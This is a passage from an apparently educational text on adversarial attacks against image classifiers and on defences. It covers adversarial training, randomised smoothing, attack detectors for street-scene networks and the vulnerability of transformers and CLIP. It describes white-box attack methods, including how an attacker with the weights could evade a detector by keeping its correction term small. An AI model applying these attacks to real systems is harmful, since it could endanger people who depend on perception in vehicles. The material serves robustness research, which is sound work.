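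Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a problem with two parts:

minimise over the weights: the average over training images of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner part is the attack. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the worst version of each image instead of on the image itself. In practice:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
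2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, usually from a random start.
3. Keep the perturbed images fixed and run a backward pass for the weights.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.
5. Discard the perturbations and repeat with the next batch.

The fourth step changes the network, so old perturbations no longer show where it is weakest. A network trained on a fixed set of perturbations could learn to resist only that set.

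The earlier two-pixel classifier computed (first pixel − 0.5) + 20 × (second pixel − 0.5), although the second pixel had nothing to do with the class. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can lower the result by 8/255 × 21, or about 0.66, which is more than enough to change the label of any class B image to A. If the second pixel's weight is zero, the attacker can lower the result by only 0.031, and every image keeps its correct label. Adversarial training favors this second classifier, while ordinary training does not, because both classifiers label all the unaltered images correctly.

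If the second pixel had carried a little information about the class, dropping it would have reduced accuracy on ordinary images. We would expect this trade-off if Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks rely on useful patterns that small perturbations can reverse.

Training against a five-step attack needs six backward passes per update instead of one. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used five steps on ImageNet and limited training to ten passes through the data to save time. With an improved training recipe, the vision transformer ViT-B reached a robust accuracy of 34.62% at ε = 4/255. The same network scored 37.52% against a 100-step PGD attack, so testing with that attack alone overstated its robustness by about three points, despite the many steps.

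Adversarial training can lower a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained three sizes of a transformer called XCiT, both with and without adversarial training. The ordinary versions scored 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% on unaltered ImageNet photographs. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained versions at 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76% on the same task, a loss of 8 to 9 points. On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained networks are almost as accurate on unaltered images as the ordinary network they are compared with, but they are also much larger.

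Adversarial training may also make a classifier less accurate in fog, which would be a problem for a car. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. The fog comes from a collection of image corruptions that also includes noise and blur. Adversarial training improves average accuracy across the whole collection, so fog seems to be an exception.

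Protection is also limited to the kind of perturbation used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other norms. A sticker that turns part of a sign from red to white changes those pixels by far more than an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows, so robust accuracy at that limit is poor evidence that a classifier will resist stickers.

### The best results so far

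These are the most robust networks in the RobustBench collection, in the version online in May 2026:

| Dataset | Limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ordinarily trained networks listed for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both score 0.00% under attack, so the improvement is large. An attacker can still make the best network misclassify about one in five of the CIFAR-10 images it would otherwise get right. The ImageNet result is for half the L∞ limit used for CIFAR-10. None of the tables covers road signs or street scenes. None of the entries is newer than 2024, though the full leaderboard contains a few more networks than the collection.

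Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from data. In the L∞ table, one design, WideResNet-70-16, reached 57.14% with the standard training images and 65.87% with extra ones, both in 2020. By 2023 it had reached 70.69% with images from a better generator. Training methods also changed over those three years, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. By then, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen from 44% to 71% in six years, and the best results tended to come from very large networks trained by industrial laboratories.

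Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, added the quality of generated training images to the scaling-law calculation. They used the results to choose network sizes and amounts of data, and trained the network that now leads the CIFAR-10 table. Their formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, however much computation is used. They consider it impractical to get far beyond their network's 74% by scaling alone.

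Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked images to people in a small study and estimated that people would agree with the original labels only about 90% of the time. In roughly 10% of cases, the perturbation had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The test assumes that δ leaves the object recognisable, so these images shouldn't count against a network. The best network is 26 points short of a perfect score but, on this estimate, about 16 points short of human performance. The same problem could affect small crops of distant road signs, where a few pixels separate a 3 from an 8, but a large Stop sign should be much less ambiguous.

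### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the label of a given image. Randomised smoothing can provide one for large networks because it treats the network as a black box:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Output the most common label.

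If the network gives this label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the output. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019. A perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and if the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap. The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. If a share p of the cloud lies on the correct side of that boundary, the cloud's centre is exactly R away from it.

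The certificate guarantees only that the majority vote over noisy copies will keep the same label within the radius R. It doesn't cover the original network, and the label may be wrong. We can't classify every possible noisy copy, so we estimate p from a sample, with a small chance of error. The sample size also limits R. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 99.993%, so R can be at most about 3.8σ.

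To cover every L∞ change of 8/255 on a 32×32 colour image, the L2 radius R would have to be 1.74. With σ = 0.25 it can't exceed about 0.95 for that sample, and adding noise to raise that limit makes the image harder to classify. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defences, including this one, were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbations. An L2 certificate of this size also gives no useful guarantee against a sticker, whose L2 norm is far larger.

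The method is also slow. Even with just 1,000 copies per picture, a classifier would have to run 30,000 times a second to keep up with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second.

### Detecting an attack instead of resisting it

A driving system might not need the right label if it could detect that something was wrong and slow down. Görnhardt and colleagues built such a detector for street scenes by changing how a network represents its classes.

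The network outputs a list of bits instead of one score per class, and each class has its own code. The codes come from a Hadamard matrix, so any two codes differ in exactly half of their bits. With four bits, the codes for four classes are 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. The network predicts each bit separately as a number between 0 and 1.

The output bits can contradict each other. An output of 1111 fits the first class perfectly, but 1110 fits no class or mixture of classes. The decoder finds the class probabilities that come closest to the output, in this case one third for each of the first three classes, and measures the size of the correction. An attack that flips the label may leave the bits inconsistent, so a large correction is a reason to suspect an attack.

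Uncertain predictions produce larger corrections even on ordinary images. Görnhardt and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to predict the size of the correction, using only unaltered images. One version of the alarm goes off when the corrections differ from the predicted sizes, and another counts the pixels or objects whose corrections are unusually large.

They report the area under the ROC curve (AuROC), which is the probability that an attacked image gets a higher alarm score than an unaltered one. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for a segmentation network on Cityscapes, at limits from 1 to 16 steps of 255:

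| Alarm | FGSM | PGD | Metzen and colleagues' attack | All perturbations, including random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of an ordinary network | 95.7% | 92.2% | 45.0% | 71.6% |
| Hadamard codes, best version | 95.9% | 96.1% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| Comparison with simplified copies of the image | 97.1% | 98.2% | 78.0% | 80.7% |

The codes helped most against the attack by Metzen and colleagues, which could not be detected from an ordinary network's uncertainty. The third alarm did about as well overall but took three times the computation. Accuracy on unaltered Cityscapes images was unchanged. On BDD100K, a more varied set of driving images, accuracy dropped by about two points and the best overall AuROC was only about 71%.

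In tests of the detector Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs, the best version of the alarm scored about 94% on attacks that added false objects or changed labels. It scored 70.6% on attacks that made objects vanish, which matter most for pedestrians. The score was probably lower because the alarm checks the objects the detector reports, so it has nothing to check when the detector misses a person.

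An AuROC of 80% is much too low for a usable alarm. Even an alarm that was wrong on only 1% of unaltered images would go off falsely 18 times a minute on a camera taking 30 pictures a second. The attacks in these tests also made no attempt to evade the alarm. Görnhardt and colleagues note that every operation in the decoder is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights could add the size of the correction to the loss and keep it small during the search. The 2018 re-test is a good reason to expect such an attack to do better.

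### Transformers and models trained on captions

White-box attacks also work on newer image models. The best ImageNet network on RobustBench is Swin-L, an adversarially trained transformer, and AutoAttack still lowers its accuracy from 78.62% to 59.68%. Undefended transformers do much worse. The transfer attack OPS fooled both ViT and Swin on more than 90% of images at a perturbation size of 16/255 without using their weights, and a white-box attacker could do at least as well.

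CLIP and similar models learn from images paired with captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP turns it into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a pedestrian". The similarities serve as logits, and each has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so FGSM and PGD apply unmodified. Both attacks also apply unmodified to vision-language models, which generate text about an image, as long as the attacker has the weights and can compute the probability of the words.

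Robustness increases slowly with the number of training images. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that ten times as much data lowered the success rate of its attacks by about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. DINOv2, which learns without labels from a carefully selected set of images, was more robust than some models trained on much larger but less carefully selected sets.

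A version of the paper with a slightly different title, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), gives results for 36 models. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects, the failure rate was 39.3% for ResNet-50, 32.2% for the vision-language model PaliGemma, 16.7% for a large version of SigLIP 2 (a recent relative of CLIP), and 9.6% for the largest DINOv2.

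These corruptions are not computed from a model's weights, so the percentages are not white-box success rates. A low failure rate in fog or blur is useful in a car, but it doesn't measure how close the nearest decision boundary is.
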